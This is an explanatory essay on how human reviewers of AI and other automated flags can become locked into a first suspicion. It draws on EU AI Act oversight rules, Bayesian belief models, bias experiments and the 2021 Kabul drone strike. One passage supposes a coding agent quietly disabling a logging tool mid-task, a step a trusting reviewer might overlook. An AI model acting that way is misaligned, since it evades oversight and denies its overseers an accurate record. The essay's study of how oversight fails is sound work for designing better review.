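# Confirmation lock-in among people who oversee AI: how long review can harden a first suspicion, and what protects against it

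## What confirmation lock-in is and why it matters for human oversight

Confirmation lock-in occurs when a person's belief governs how they read or weigh later evidence, so that the evidence can no longer change the belief. Suppose a monitoring program at a bank marks a café owner's account as possible money laundering, and a reviewer watches the account for three weeks before deciding whether to freeze it. The owner deposits cash most evenings, sends money to a relative abroad and, in the second week, deposits nothing for four days. An honest owner who had a relative abroad and caught the flu would leave the same record. But the reviewer reads the deposits as dirty money, the transfer as a payout and the quiet days as an attempt to avoid attention, and by the end of the three weeks she is certain the owner is laundering money.

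The reviewer is an overseer, a person whose job is to judge whether an AI system's output, alert or action should stand. The program's alert is the flag, the first signal from a machine or a person that marks something as suspect. A flag can attach to a bank account, a vehicle, a patient's case, a social media post, or one run of an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator in monitoring. The bank's reviewer was actively involved for three weeks.

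### Automation bias, anchoring and confirmation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and neglect information that contradicts it. A reviewer with this bias freezes the account because the program flagged it, without opening the tax return on file, which declares the café's cash income. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, link the bias to errors of commission (acting on a wrong output) and errors of omission (missing a problem the machine didn't report). The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that psychologists treat the bias mainly as a problem of attention.

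In anchoring, a first number or impression pulls a later estimate toward it. If the program displays a risk score of 90 out of 100, the reviewer may find that too high and settle on 70, while a colleague who never saw the score would have said 30. The reference entry *Confirmation bias* groups anchoring with the primacy effect, in which early information counts for more than it should.

Confirmation bias is seeking, reading or weighing evidence in favour of what one already believes. Even a reviewer who pays close attention can do this. She may open every record she can find, but search for cash deposits, forget the supplier invoices, and take the quiet days as a sign of caution. In *Confirmation Bias*, a review of the experimental literature, the psychologist Raymond Nickerson (1998) distinguishes this usually unwitting bias from the work of a prosecutor, who knowingly builds a one-sided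 case. He argues that people also favour a hypothesis when they have no stake in the answer, so a reviewer who gains nothing by freezing the account can still be biased.

A reviewer is locked in when nothing the café owner could plausibly do would clear him. None of these biases amounts to that by itself. An anchored reviewer may still become less suspicious when the invoices arrive, and one who deferred to the program may change her mind as soon as a supervisor makes her open the file. The nearest established term in psychology is belief persistence, which Nickerson applies to beliefs that survive fairly compelling evidence against them. Accident researchers call it fixation or cognitive lockup when an operator fails to revise a first reading of a situation.

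When a hasty verdict comes from confirmation bias, a longer and more careful review may only give the reviewer more material to misread. Such a review is a good remedy for automation bias, where the problem is that nobody looked.

### When more observation corrects a mistaken flag

Institutions do have a sound reason to keep watching. If the café owner is honest, three weeks of watching will tend to turn up evidence that a launderer would be less likely to produce, such as coffee deliveries that match the takings. Each finding shifts the balance a little, and as they accumulate, the original flag becomes a smaller share of the evidence.

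This works only if the reviewer judges each item on its own merits, by asking how probable it is if the owner launders money and how probable it is if he does not. She should adjust her suspicion only by the ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio. An evening cash deposit is about equally probable either way, so it is neutral evidence and should not change her suspicion. She can legitimately start from the flag, but if she also lets it determine how she reads the first deposit, she counts it twice, and she counts it again with each further deposit she reads that way. Even twenty deposits read this way add little evidence beyond the original alert.

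She also needs a fair sample. A reviewer who chooses to look only at cash deposits can judge each one correctly and still never see the invoices.

Nickerson describes a tendency, known as pseudodiagnosticity, to consider only how well an observation fits the favoured hypothesis, rather than how well it also fits the alternative. For example, a reviewer may reason that a launderer would deposit cash in the evening. This is true and feels like confirmation, but it isn't informative until the reviewer asks whether an honest café owner would do the same. Nickerson cites the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth-Marom, who argued that this omission accounts for much of what researchers had interpreted as confirmation bias. If they are right, much of the problem is that reviewers don't consider the alternative, which is probably easier to fix than a wish to be proved right.

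High confidence alone is not a sign of lock-in. A reviewer who has found forged invoices and payments to a known shell company should be nearly certain of fraud, and one unremarkable week should barely change her mind. But she is not locked in, because she would still lower her suspicion if the invoices proved genuine and the shell company turned out to be a real business. A workable test is whether a reviewer can name in advance a finding that would lower her suspicion, and whether she does lower it when that finding appears.

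A reviewer can be locked in to a true belief too. Nickerson points out that confirmation bias can act on true beliefs as well as false ones, and can make a well-founded belief stronger than the evidence warrants. A locked-in reviewer may be right about the café, but she would have reached the same verdict about an innocent man.

### Towards "guilty" and towards "harmless"

Lock-in towards "guilty" leads an overseer to act on a false alarm, as in the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians after hours of surveillance. Lock-in towards "harmless" starts from trust and leads the overseer to explain away warning signs. For example, if a coding agent with a long clean history is repairing a database, a reviewer may read in the record that it switched off a logging tool halfway through. A suspicious reviewer sees this as concealment, while a trusting one sees it as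 a routine step to speed up the job and perhaps does not slow down to read the next few lines.

Reviewers can develop such trust before they have read anything. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) study how people check the work of AI models that may know more than they do. They suggest that even highly trained evaluators may assume a model is extremely competent, since otherwise nobody would be paying them to evaluate it. It is then easy to assume that the model is also aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the goals its developers intend.

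Deferring to a machine can contribute to either error, depending on whether its verdict was "suspicious" or "no problem found", so general advice to distrust the machine is a poor remedy. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias can lead people to discount AI outputs too much, which harms the organisation and possibly the rights of the people it decides about.

An institution that relies on complaints to learn about reviewers' errors will hear mostly about false alarms. The café owner will complain about his frozen account, but nobody complains when a reviewer wrongly clears a launderer or overlooks a disabled log, at least until the damage shows.

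### Reinterpretation and underweighting

A reviewer's belief can withstand contrary evidence through reinterpretation, where she reads neutral or contrary evidence as support, or through underweighting, where she recognises contrary evidence as contrary but lets it count for too little. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure of laundering when she sees the tax return that declares the café's cash income. If she reinterprets the return, she reasons that a careful launderer would file one, and goes up to 85 per cent. If she underweights it, she accepts that it counts in the owner's favour but goes down only to 78, when it might have justified 50. Francis Bacon described both habits in 1620, in a passage that Nickerson quotes. He wrote that the mind that has adopted an opinion "draws all things else to support and agree with it", and neglects or sets aside the instances on the other side.

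She freezes the account either way, but reinterpretation and underweighting have different effects if she keeps watching. With reinterpretation, she counts an ordinary day as a sign of guilt. Most days in a long watch are ordinary, so she becomes more convinced of her mistake just by watching longer. With underweighting, an ordinary day changes nothing, and a contrary finding still moves her belief in the right direction, though too slowly. A longer review then helps, except when the record mixes incriminating and exculpatory items. A reviewer who counts the incriminating items in full and the exculpatory ones at half their value will grow more suspicious even if the two sides balance.

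If overseers misread the evidence, protection has to work while they are reading it, for example by having a second person interpret the item without having seen the flag. If they read it correctly but weigh it badly, a written tally or a fixed rule for combining items may help more. Researchers cannot tell from a final verdict which error occurred, so they have to find out how the reviewer interpreted each item when she saw it.

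### What EU law asks of human overseers

Confirmation lock-in matters because institutions rely on human review to catch AI errors, and legislators have begun to require it. European data protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, so whether a person makes the decision has legal consequences. But that person's role can be nominal, as in the SCHUFA case that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss. There, the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision where the later loan decision depended decisively on it, even if a person had formal power to decide otherwise.

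Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*). The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples of high-risk systems, including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers, and biometric systems that identify people at a distance. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely automatically or too heavily on the output, which the Act calls automation bias.

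The article adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This comes closest to a safeguard against lock-in, but the article doesn't specify whether the second person may know what the first concluded. National or EU law may also waive the rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a mistaken match can do a person great harm.

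Laux and Ruschemeier observe that automation bias is the only psychological bias mentioned in the Act, although overseers are probably prone to others, including confirmation bias. This gap matters for long reviews. Awareness of automation bias may help an overseer when the flag arrives, but it gives her no particular help in the third week, when she is relying on her own reading of the account and no longer feels that she is relying on the program. The power to override the output is of little use to someone who is convinced that it is right.

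Laux and Ruschemeier raise two further difficulties. The first is that the Act makes the provider responsible for awareness of automation bias, but the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, controls much of what causes it, such as workload and training. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it does not mention bias. The second difficulty is that being aware of bias is different from reducing it, and a provider might think a warning in the manual is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 should be read as requiring measures that work, and they want the technical standards under the Act to refer to current research on all the relevant biases. The EDPS (2026) likewise holds that how well human oversight works depends significantly on how it is designed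 and implemented in practice.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus (Euronews, 2025). The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*).

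The delay was partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline records that by October 2026 only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Providers have no harmonised standard on human oversight to follow, but the people drafting one can still consider evidence about how reviewers go wrong.

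That evidence comes from formal models of belief, from investigations of military strikes and other incidents, and from experiments with intelligence analysts, air-defence officers and physicians. The rest comes from patient records, content-moderation decisions, and studies of people and AI systems that judge AI work.

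## Models of how belief builds up over a sequence of observations

Bayes' rule sets out how far a new observation should change a belief, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a suspicion are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a reviewer who sees a 20 per cent chance of laundering holds odds of 1 to 4. When she observes something new, she multiplies:

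new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 2 doubles her odds, a ratio of 1/2 halves them, and neutral evidence, with a ratio of 1, leaves them unchanged. Because she only multiplies, the order of the observations doesn't affect her final odds. Researchers often take logarithms of the ratios so that they can add them instead of multiplying, and a neutral item then counts as zero.

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald turned this arithmetic into a rule for when to stop looking, the sequential probability ratio test. The investigator first chooses the error rates she will accept. Suppose she accepts a 1 per cent chance of condemning an honest owner and a 10 per cent chance of clearing a launderer. Wald's formulas give an upper threshold of 0.90/0.01, or 90, and a lower one of 0.10/0.99, or about a tenth. She multiplies together the likelihood ratios of the observations as they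 arrive. She upholds the suspicion if the product reaches 90, drops it if the product falls to a tenth, and otherwise keeps watching. For independent observations of the same kind, no other test with the same error rates requires fewer observations on average.

The test is a useful standard for a long review because the investigator must fix the thresholds in advance and take each ratio from how launderers and honest owners behave, regardless of what she currently believes about this owner. A year of ordinary days brings her no closer to either threshold, and if nothing else turns up, she has to close the case undecided.

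### Eight observations of a flagged account

Suppose that 1 per cent of a bank's accounts are used to launder money, and that the monitoring program flags 90 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. Among 10,000 accounts, it flags 90 laundering accounts and 495 harmless ones, so a flagged account has about a 15 per cent chance of being used for laundering. The flag's likelihood ratio is 90/5, or 18, so it raises the odds of laundering from 1:99 to 18:99.

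The reviewer now sees eight evening cash deposits, all neutral, so she should still be at 15 per cent. But if she reads each deposit as slightly incriminating, with a ratio of 1.5, the eight readings multiply her odds by about 26 and take her to 82 per cent. No single reading is a glaring mistake, since she only thinks a launderer 1.5 times as likely as an honest owner to make the deposit. To get back to 15 per cent, she would have to find something 26 times more probable from an honest owner and read it correctly. Under Wald's test with a threshold of 90, twelve neutral deposits misread this way would be enough to uphold the suspicion.

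The example for underweighting is a mixed record in which four items have a ratio of 2 and four have a ratio of 1/2, so they cancel. If the reviewer gives the contrary items half their weight on the logarithmic scale, she treats each ratio of 1/2 as about 0.71. The supporting items then multiply her odds by 16, but the contrary ones divide them by only 4, so she ends at 42 per cent. The table shows both errors, with the mixed items arriving in pairs.

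| Observations seen | Correct belief | Neutral items, each misread at 1.5 | Mixed items, contrary ones at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 29% | 20% |
| 4 | 15% | 48% | 27% |
| 6 | 15% | 67% | 34% |
| 8 | 15% | 82% | 42% |

The underweighting reviewer goes wrong more slowly, but she continues past 42 per cent and reaches 85 per cent after twenty items of the same mixed kind.

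### Why more evidence may not correct a misreading

In *First Impressions Matter*, the economists Rabin and Schrag (1999) worked out when observing for long enough will correct a biased reviewer. In their model, two hypotheses start out equally likely, and each signal points to the true one with probability θ, which is between one half and 1. When a signal contradicts the hypothesis that the person currently thinks more likely, she misreads it as support for that hypothesis with probability q. She reads supporting signals correctly, doesn't know that she misreads any signals, and applies Bayes' rule without error to what she thinks she saw.

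Suppose the café owner is honest but the reviewer leans towards laundering. A signal can seem to support laundering in two ways. It may really point that way by bad luck, which has probability 1 − θ, or it may point to honesty and she misreads it, which has probability qθ. If the two add up to more than one half, she will on average see more support than contradiction for a false belief, and the longer she watches the surer she tends to become. This happens when

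q > 1 − 1/(2θ)

If signals are right 75 per cent of the time, the critical rate of misreading is one in three. Below that rate she always reaches the truth eventually, but above it she may become certain of the wrong hypothesis and stay certain of it however many signals she receives. Rabin and Schrag calculate the chance of this as 13 per cent if she misreads half of the contrary signals. If signals are right only 60 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 34 per cent at the same rate of misreading.

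Those figures are for a reviewer who starts out neutral. If she instead starts 60 per cent sure of the wrong hypothesis, receives signals that are right 55 per cent of the time and misreads a third of those that contradict her belief, she has nearly an 80 per cent chance of never recovering. As the signals approach pure noise, any rate of misreading makes it almost certain that she will keep her initial error. Rabin and Schrag wonder whether people pay attention to feedback that weak, but overseers whose job is to watch an account or a vehicle probably do.

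The model also implies that a supervisor should sometimes trust a reviewer's conclusion less, and sometimes more, than her stated confidence suggests. Suppose a reviewer with a very strong bias (q = 0.95) reports four signals for laundering and three against, each right 75 per cent of the time. She is 75 per cent sure of laundering. Someone who knew about her bias would put the chance at only 39 per cent. She would have reported most signals as incriminating whatever they were, so the three she reported as contrary are stronger evidence. A record this mixed is very unlikely with such a strong bias. But with weaker signals (right 60 per cent of the time) and a misreading rate of one half, there is a 27 per cent chance that, after fifty signals, someone who knew about her bias would think her belief probably wrong. By contrast, a reviewer who has recently changed her mind is likely to be less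 confident than she should be, because she spent most of the review misreading evidence for the view she now holds.

The person in the model misreads evidence in favour of whichever hypothesis she thinks more likely, so a reviewer who correctly puts the chance that the café is laundering money at 15 per cent would misread evidence in the owner's favour. To lean towards "guilty", she would first have to overrate the flag, most easily by forgetting that only 1 per cent of accounts launder money. If she started from even odds instead, the flag's ratio of 18 would bring her to 95 per cent. Knowing the base rate therefore protects her from locking in on "guilty", but she could still lock in on "harmless".

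In Rabin and Schrag's model, the reviewer sometimes misreads contrary evidence as support for what she already believes. They say that a model in which she merely overlooks it would behave in broadly the same way. This is true, but she has to overlook more of it to go wrong. With signals that are right 75 per cent of the time, she drifts towards a false belief if she misreads more than a third of the contrary signals, or if she overlooks more than two thirds of them. She can also drift if she notices every contrary signal but gives it only a fraction of its logarithmic weight. This happens when the fraction is below (1 − θ)/θ, where θ is the probability that a signal is right. The threshold is one third for signals that are right 75 per cent of the time and two thirds for signals that are right 60 per cent of the time. A reviewer who halves the weight of contrary evidence would therefore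 reach the truth eventually with the 75 per cent signals, but might never reach it with the 60 per cent signals, even though she correctly reads which way each one points.

### Whether people misread evidence or discount it

Experiments with meaningful material suggest that people's existing beliefs do change how they interpret it. Rabin and Schrag describe one by Darley and Gross, who asked seventy undergraduates to judge a nine-year-old girl's school abilities. Some students only saw her playing, in either a well-off or a poor neighbourhood, and those shown the well-off one put her reading level 0.39 of a school grade higher. Other students saw her in one of the two neighbourhoods and then watched a tape of her answering questions with mixed success. The tape was the same for all of them, yet the gap was 0.96 of a grade. Because the experimenters created the initial beliefs themselves,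 in groups that were otherwise alike, lasting differences between students in how they interpret evidence can't explain the result.

The psychologist Edward Russo and his colleagues call this information distortion, and they measured it item by item. In a typical study, participants choose between two unfamiliar restaurants and rate how far each new fact favours one or the other. They rate the facts as more favourable to whichever restaurant is ahead at the time than a control group does. When the researchers arranged the facts to give one brand an early lead, roughly 70 per cent of participants chose it.

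A reviewer usually has one suspect and no rival to compare it with. *Information distortion in the evaluation of a single option* (Bond, Carlson and colleagues, 2007) reports three experiments in which people distorted information even without a rival option. They formed an early liking or dislike and rated later facts to match. Bond and colleagues propose that people seek coherence between new information and what they already think, so even a neutral fact can look bad to someone with a poor first impression. The experiments showed reinterpretation in the strict sense, because participants rated each fact as it arrived. The stakes were low, though, and the participants had no training in judging evidence.

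The results are different in tasks where there is little to interpret. In *Confirmation bias through selective overweighting of choice-consistent evidence*, Talluri, Urai and colleagues (2018) showed ten people a cloud of moving dots and asked whether it was drifting clockwise or anticlockwise of a line. They then showed a second cloud and asked for the average direction of both. People gave the second cloud more weight when it agreed with their answer than when it didn't. The effect depended more on the answer they had given than on the dots they had seen, and it appeared again when 21 people averaged numbers.

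Confidence makes this worse. In *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, Rollwage, Loosen and colleagues (2020) altered the dots in a way that raised people's confidence without making them more accurate. Those whose confidence rose most became less willing to change their minds. In recordings of the brain's magnetic fields (magnetoencephalography, or MEG), the build-up of contrary evidence largely disappeared after a confident answer. Rabin and Schrag had suspected that misreading becomes more frequent as a belief strengthens, but they kept its rate constant for simplicity.

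*Confirmation bias through selective readout of information encoded in human parietal cortex* (Park, Arazi and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating misreading from underweighting. Thirty people saw twelve small discs one after another and estimated the position around which the discs were scattered. After six discs, they either said whether that position lay left or right, or received a cue that was right 75 per cent of the time. MEG recordings showed that the brain still encoded the contrary discs precisely, but those discs had less influence on the final estimate, which is underweighting. Park and colleagues think people could therefore still correct themselves deliberately. The cue, which most resembles an alert, had a weaker effect than the person's own answer. If this carries over to real reviews, asking reviewers for an early verdict may do more harm than showing them an alert.

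In these tasks, a disc on a screen is either left or right, so nobody can explain it away as something a careful launderer would have put there. The results show that people can underweight contrary evidence without reinterpreting it. Reviewers of bank records or agent trajectories might also reinterpret such evidence to fit their suspicion, and these tasks can't rule that out.

Some of the bias comes from choosing what to look at. In *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, participants gathered more information about an option they had already chosen, especially when they were confident, and this made them more likely to stick with a wrong choice. The effect disappeared when the experimenter decided what they saw. Talluri and Park controlled what their participants saw and still found a bias, so a balanced file probably reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

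### Models and experiments that favour the latest evidence

Other models predict nearly the opposite of lock-in, with later evidence counting for more than earlier evidence. In the belief-adjustment model that Hogarth and Einhorn published in 1992, people start from their current belief and adjust it after each item. A contrary item lowers the belief in proportion to how high it already is, and a supporting item raises it in proportion to how far it is from certainty. For example, a reviewer might start out 50 per cent sure of wrongdoing, then see one incriminating item that moves her halfway to 100 and one exculpatory item that moves her halfway to 0. If the incriminating item comes first, she goes up to 75 per cent and then down to 37.5. If it comes last, she goes down to 25 and then up to 62.5.

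The model implies that contrary evidence has more impact on a strong belief than on a weak one, as Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*. Researchers have tested this prediction with air-defence officers. According to *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990), the model predicts no order effect when all the evidence points one way. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports experiments that found the expected recency effects with mixed evidence, even after training. The model can also produce primacy. Bond and colleagues note that the outcome depends on how many items there are, how complex they are and how often people update, and that recency should dominate in short and simple tasks. Watching an account for three weeks is neither short nor simple, so recency may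 not dominate there.

Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, get a similar result from a different assumption, that people give too little weight to what they believed before. Such a person overreacts to news, and under a natural reading of the model her belief never settles, because it keeps following the most recent signals. She is very unlikely to become locked into a first suspicion, but she could easily freeze the café's account after a day of suspicious signals.

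Recent experiments show that people can update rather well when they know how strong the evidence is. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) paid online participants to guess which of two decks they were drawing from, having told them the share of blue and orange cards in each. When four draws from decks split 60:40 gave three cards of one colour and one of the other, the correct probability for the likelier deck was 69 per cent, and the average answer was 68.7. Between a quarter and a third of participants overreacted when the last card contradicted the earlier ones, often so much that they switched to the wrong deck. Sarnoff excluded people who made mistakes in half or more of their decisions, which makes the average look somewhat more accurate than it otherwise would.

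Even the careful majority showed some of the problem. When updating step by step, they reacted more to cards that agreed with the run so far, and less to cards that didn't, than when Sarnoff gave them the same starting probability and showed them one card. By the fourth card, when that card agreed with the majority of cards, participants' beliefs were on average 7 percentage points more extreme with the 60:40 decks and 14 points more extreme with the 80:20 decks.

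Agranov and Reshidi (2026), in *Disentangling Suboptimal Updating*, studied how the way evidence is presented affects people's judgements. In one of their problems, a project has an 85 per cent chance of failing, and a test that is right 80 per cent of the time predicts success. The correct chance of success is 41 per cent, but many participants answer about 80, as if only the test counted. When Agranov and Reshidi presented the same information as two test results side by side, participants no longer neglected the starting probability. In harder problems, where both sources were more accurate, showing the stronger one last worked better.

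Everyone could see whether a card was blue, and the experimenters told participants exactly how strong the evidence from each card was. An overseer has to estimate the likelihood ratio for a cash deposit or a disabled log herself, and what she already believes can influence that estimate. The good results with cards therefore don't contradict the poor results with restaurants and schoolgirls. Together, they suggest that reviewers need more help judging the strength of each piece of evidence than combining the pieces afterwards.

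### Counting the same evidence more than once

A reviewer can weigh each item correctly on its own and still accumulate false support if the items aren't independent. Suppose the café's file contains the program's alert and a note calling the account suspicious, written by a colleague who had seen only the alert. If the reviewer gives the note the same ratio of 18 as the alert, she goes from 15 to 77 per cent without learning anything new. The correct ratio for a second report compares how probable that report is under each hypothesis, given the first report. For a note that merely repeats the alert, that ratio is 1.

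Teams can reach agreement in the same way, even when their members' own readings differ. Suppose five analysts judge in turn whether a case is suspicious or harmless, both are equally likely at the start, and each analyst's own reading is right 70 per cent of the time. The first two read the case as suspicious and say so. The third reads it as harmless, but she has heard two verdicts to the contrary, so the odds still favour suspicion by 7 to 3 and she sensibly agrees. The fourth and fifth are in the same position. Economists call this an information cascade. A supervisor who treats the five verdicts as independent would put the probability that the case is suspicious at 99 per cent, but the verdicts reflect only the first two readings, which justify 84 per cent.

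The third analyst's own reading never reached the supervisor, so the team can be wrong even though no one misread the evidence or clung to a belief. If the case is harmless, the first two analysts will both be wrong 9 per cent of the time, and even a hundred more analysts who follow their lead won't correct the error.

### When a belief may properly shape the reading

A reviewer can reasonably use what she already knows when she judges new evidence. If a thermometer in a kitchen shows 60 degrees, a sensible person suspects the thermometer. Similarly, a reviewer with strong grounds for suspecting the café owner may doubt an unreliable witness who defends the owner. Under Bayes' rule, a surprising report is also evidence that its source is unreliable. But if the witness is at worst guessing at random, his report should still lower her suspicion a little. She can give it little weight, but she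 shouldn't count it as a sign of guilt.

Two people can sometimes see the same data and correctly move in opposite directions. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) show this in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how facts affect one another's probabilities. Suppose one reviewer has good reason to think that news of the bank's inquiry reached the café owner, while another has heard that he was ill. Four days without deposits should make the first reviewer more suspicious than before and the second slightly less suspicious. The same researchers found in simulations for an earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, that such divergence was relatively common among the models they considered. They also ran an experiment, reported in 2014, in which people tended to update in the directions that the correct analysis predicts.

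The philosopher Thomas Kelly offered a related defence in 2008. People look harder for flaws in evidence they dislike, but the flaws they find may be real. Someone who finds errors in a tax return has good reason to rely on it less, even if she checked it only because she was suspicious. The weakness in her reasoning is that she didn't check the evidence on the other side as carefully.

These defences fail when the reviewer uses her belief to classify an item and then counts the classified item as new support. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure of laundering and finds an invoice with a smudged name that could be that of a known shell company or a coffee wholesaler. The smudge would look the same either way. She may reasonably guess that it is the shell company, but the guess comes entirely from what she already believed, so she should stay at 80 per cent. If she writes "invoice from shell company"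 in the file and gives it the ratio of 10 that a legible one might deserve, her confidence rises to 98 per cent. The next reviewer, who reads only the file, can't tell that the name was smudged.

In *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2017) model people who interpret each unclear signal in light of their current belief, then form a new belief from the interpretations. The paper calls this double updating. An earlier version, *Updating Beliefs with Ambiguous Evidence*, points out that remembering only the interpretation takes less effort than remembering the full signal, but loses information. The results of an online experiment, in which people interpreted summaries of research on climate change and the death penalty, were consistent with the model. An experiment on financial advice by Agnew, Bateman and colleagues also supported models in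 which people use unclear signals to confirm what they already believe.

Rabin and Schrag give the example of a teacher who marks an unclear exam answer generously because the student is usually good. This is reasonable, but the teacher makes a mistake by later taking the high mark as further proof that the student is good. They also retell Karl Popper's story about the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained a child's case without seeing the child and justified this by his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that this experience presumably now included the new case too.

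An outsider can notice double updating without deciding how a reviewer should have read any particular item. Under the standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's present belief must equal the average of the beliefs she expects to hold later. If she could foresee that more watching would make her more suspicious on average, she should be more suspicious already. The philosopher Kevin Dorst calls this the martingale property in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, and argues that most rational explanations of polarization overlook it. He doesn't conclude that people who polarize predictably are irrational, and in *Rational Polarization* he rejects the standard assumptions instead. A bank can use the property whether or not predictable polarization is rational. If its reviewers put the chance of money laundering at an average of 15 per cent when they open flagged cases and 40 per cent when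 they close them, either they rated the flags too low at the start or the watching itself is making them suspicious. The bank can find out which by checking how many of those accounts turned out to launder money.

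## The Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021

In Kabul on 29 August 2021, a US military team watched a white Toyota Corolla for eight hours and became convinced that it carried a bomb, when it was actually carrying containers of water. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, a US aid organisation. The team's missile killed him, two other men and seven children.

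On 29 August 2021, US forces were in the last days of their evacuation from Kabul airport. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan, had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghan civilians at one of the airport's gates. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of US Central Command, which ran American operations in Afghanistan, described the day of the strike in detail at a briefing on 17 September. U.S. Central Command (2021) published the transcript.

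### Eight hours of surveillance

In the 36 hours before the strike, commanders at the airport and in the strike cell, the team in Qatar that carried it out, received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats. McKenzie said some of it matched the drone footage of the city and some conflicted with it. The reported threats included rockets, suicide vests and car bombs, and a white Toyota Corolla appeared repeatedly in the reports. The strongest lead was a compound that ISIS-K planners were using, according to the intelligence. On the morning of the 29th, as many as six Reaper drones were watching it.

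At 8:52 a white Corolla pulled in. Two men got out, met a third man and took a bag from him. The drones followed the car south, and at 9:05 it picked up another man with a bag. At 9:35 it reached a second compound, which McKenzie later identified as an office of Ahmadi's employer, and the men went inside. At 11:19 they unloaded bags and jugs from the trunk, and three minutes later they drove off. At about that time, US forces learned from a sensitive source that an ISIS-K cell leader in Kabul was dropping off supplies.

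The car stopped at an office building from 12:11 to 1:27 and was back at the aid organisation's office by 2:00. Men then loaded the trunk with items that the strike cell took for explosives. At 3:47 the car left with four men in it. It dropped off the three passengers one by one, the second a few hundred metres from the first compound and the last at 4:39.

At 4:51 the car backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, the closest it had been all day. A man walked up to it, and the strike cell took him for an accomplice. The team fired a single Hellfire missile at 4:53, while the car was stationary, thinking this timing would reduce the risk to civilians.

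McKenzie told reporters that over such a day "you begin to build probabilities". He said the decision to strike came from the "cumulative force" of the intelligence, the car's position, its closeness to the airport and the imminence of the threat.

### What the strike cell inferred and what was happening

Ahmadi was having an ordinary day at work. The table compares what the drones showed with how the strike cell interpreted it, as far as is publicly known, and with what was happening. The last column gives a rough judgement of how strong each observation was as evidence of an attack.

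| What the drones showed | The strike cell's reading | What was happening | Worth as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A white Corolla arrives at the watched compound | The car in the threat reports | Ahmadi was driving the commonest model in the country | Some, if the compound was the right one |
| A man hands over a bag | Explosives | Ahmadi's boss gave him a laptop bag | Neutral |
| Men unload bags and jugs at 11:19 | A possible match for the cell leader with supplies | They were at an aid organisation's office | Slight |
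| Passengers get in and out | Movements that fitted the intelligence | Ahmadi was giving colleagues lifts | Neutral |
| Men load containers with care | Explosives | The containers held water | Close to neutral |
| The car backs into a courtyard and a man walks up | A bomb close to the airport, and an accomplice | Ahmadi was home, and the man was his cousin | Neutral, or slightly against |

The bag is the clearest example of the team treating a neutral item as support for its suspicion. Kaufman and Liebermann, in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*, report that service members assumed it contained explosives because the airport bomber had carried a computer bag three days earlier. This is the pseudodiagnostic reasoning Nickerson describes, since a bomber might well carry such a bag but many people also carry one to work.

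The containers are a similar case. Ahmadi was taking water home because the supply there was erratic, according to *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, a critique by a former US official in Just Security. Airwars (2023), a group that tracks civilian casualties, published an excerpt from an interview for Central Command's own investigation. In it, an official said that the driver had loaded the car "carefully" and "gingerly", and that this had contributed to the decision to strike. Throwing the containers into the trunk would have been good evidence against explosives, so the men's care was some evidence for them. But full water containers are heavy, and most people would load them carefully too.

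Ahmadi's car matched the threat reports, but so would many others. Suppose that Kabul had 10,000 white Corollas and that the attackers were using one of them. The description alone would then give any particular white Corolla a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the right one. Nearly all the grounds for suspecting Ahmadi therefore came from where he stopped at 8:52. If that compound was the wrong one, his car was no more likely than any other white Corolla to be the attackers'.

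The report of a cell leader dropping off supplies happened to match Ahmadi's stop, and a careful analyst could have given it a little weight. But many cars are being unloaded at any given minute in a city of several million people. The stop would have counted in Ahmadi's favour if the team had known that the car was outside an aid organisation's office, but according to Just Security, they apparently did not know.

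By the end of the afternoon, Ahmadi had dropped off all his passengers and parked at a house, as a commuter would. McKenzie said the team was very concerned because the car could now reach the airport in moments. The car's location would make a bomb more dangerous, but it was only weak evidence that the car contained one. McKenzie listed the car's nearness to the airport together with the intelligence, as if both had made the threat more probable. A team that confuses how dangerous a bomb would be with how likely it is to exist can grow more certain without learning anything about the driver.

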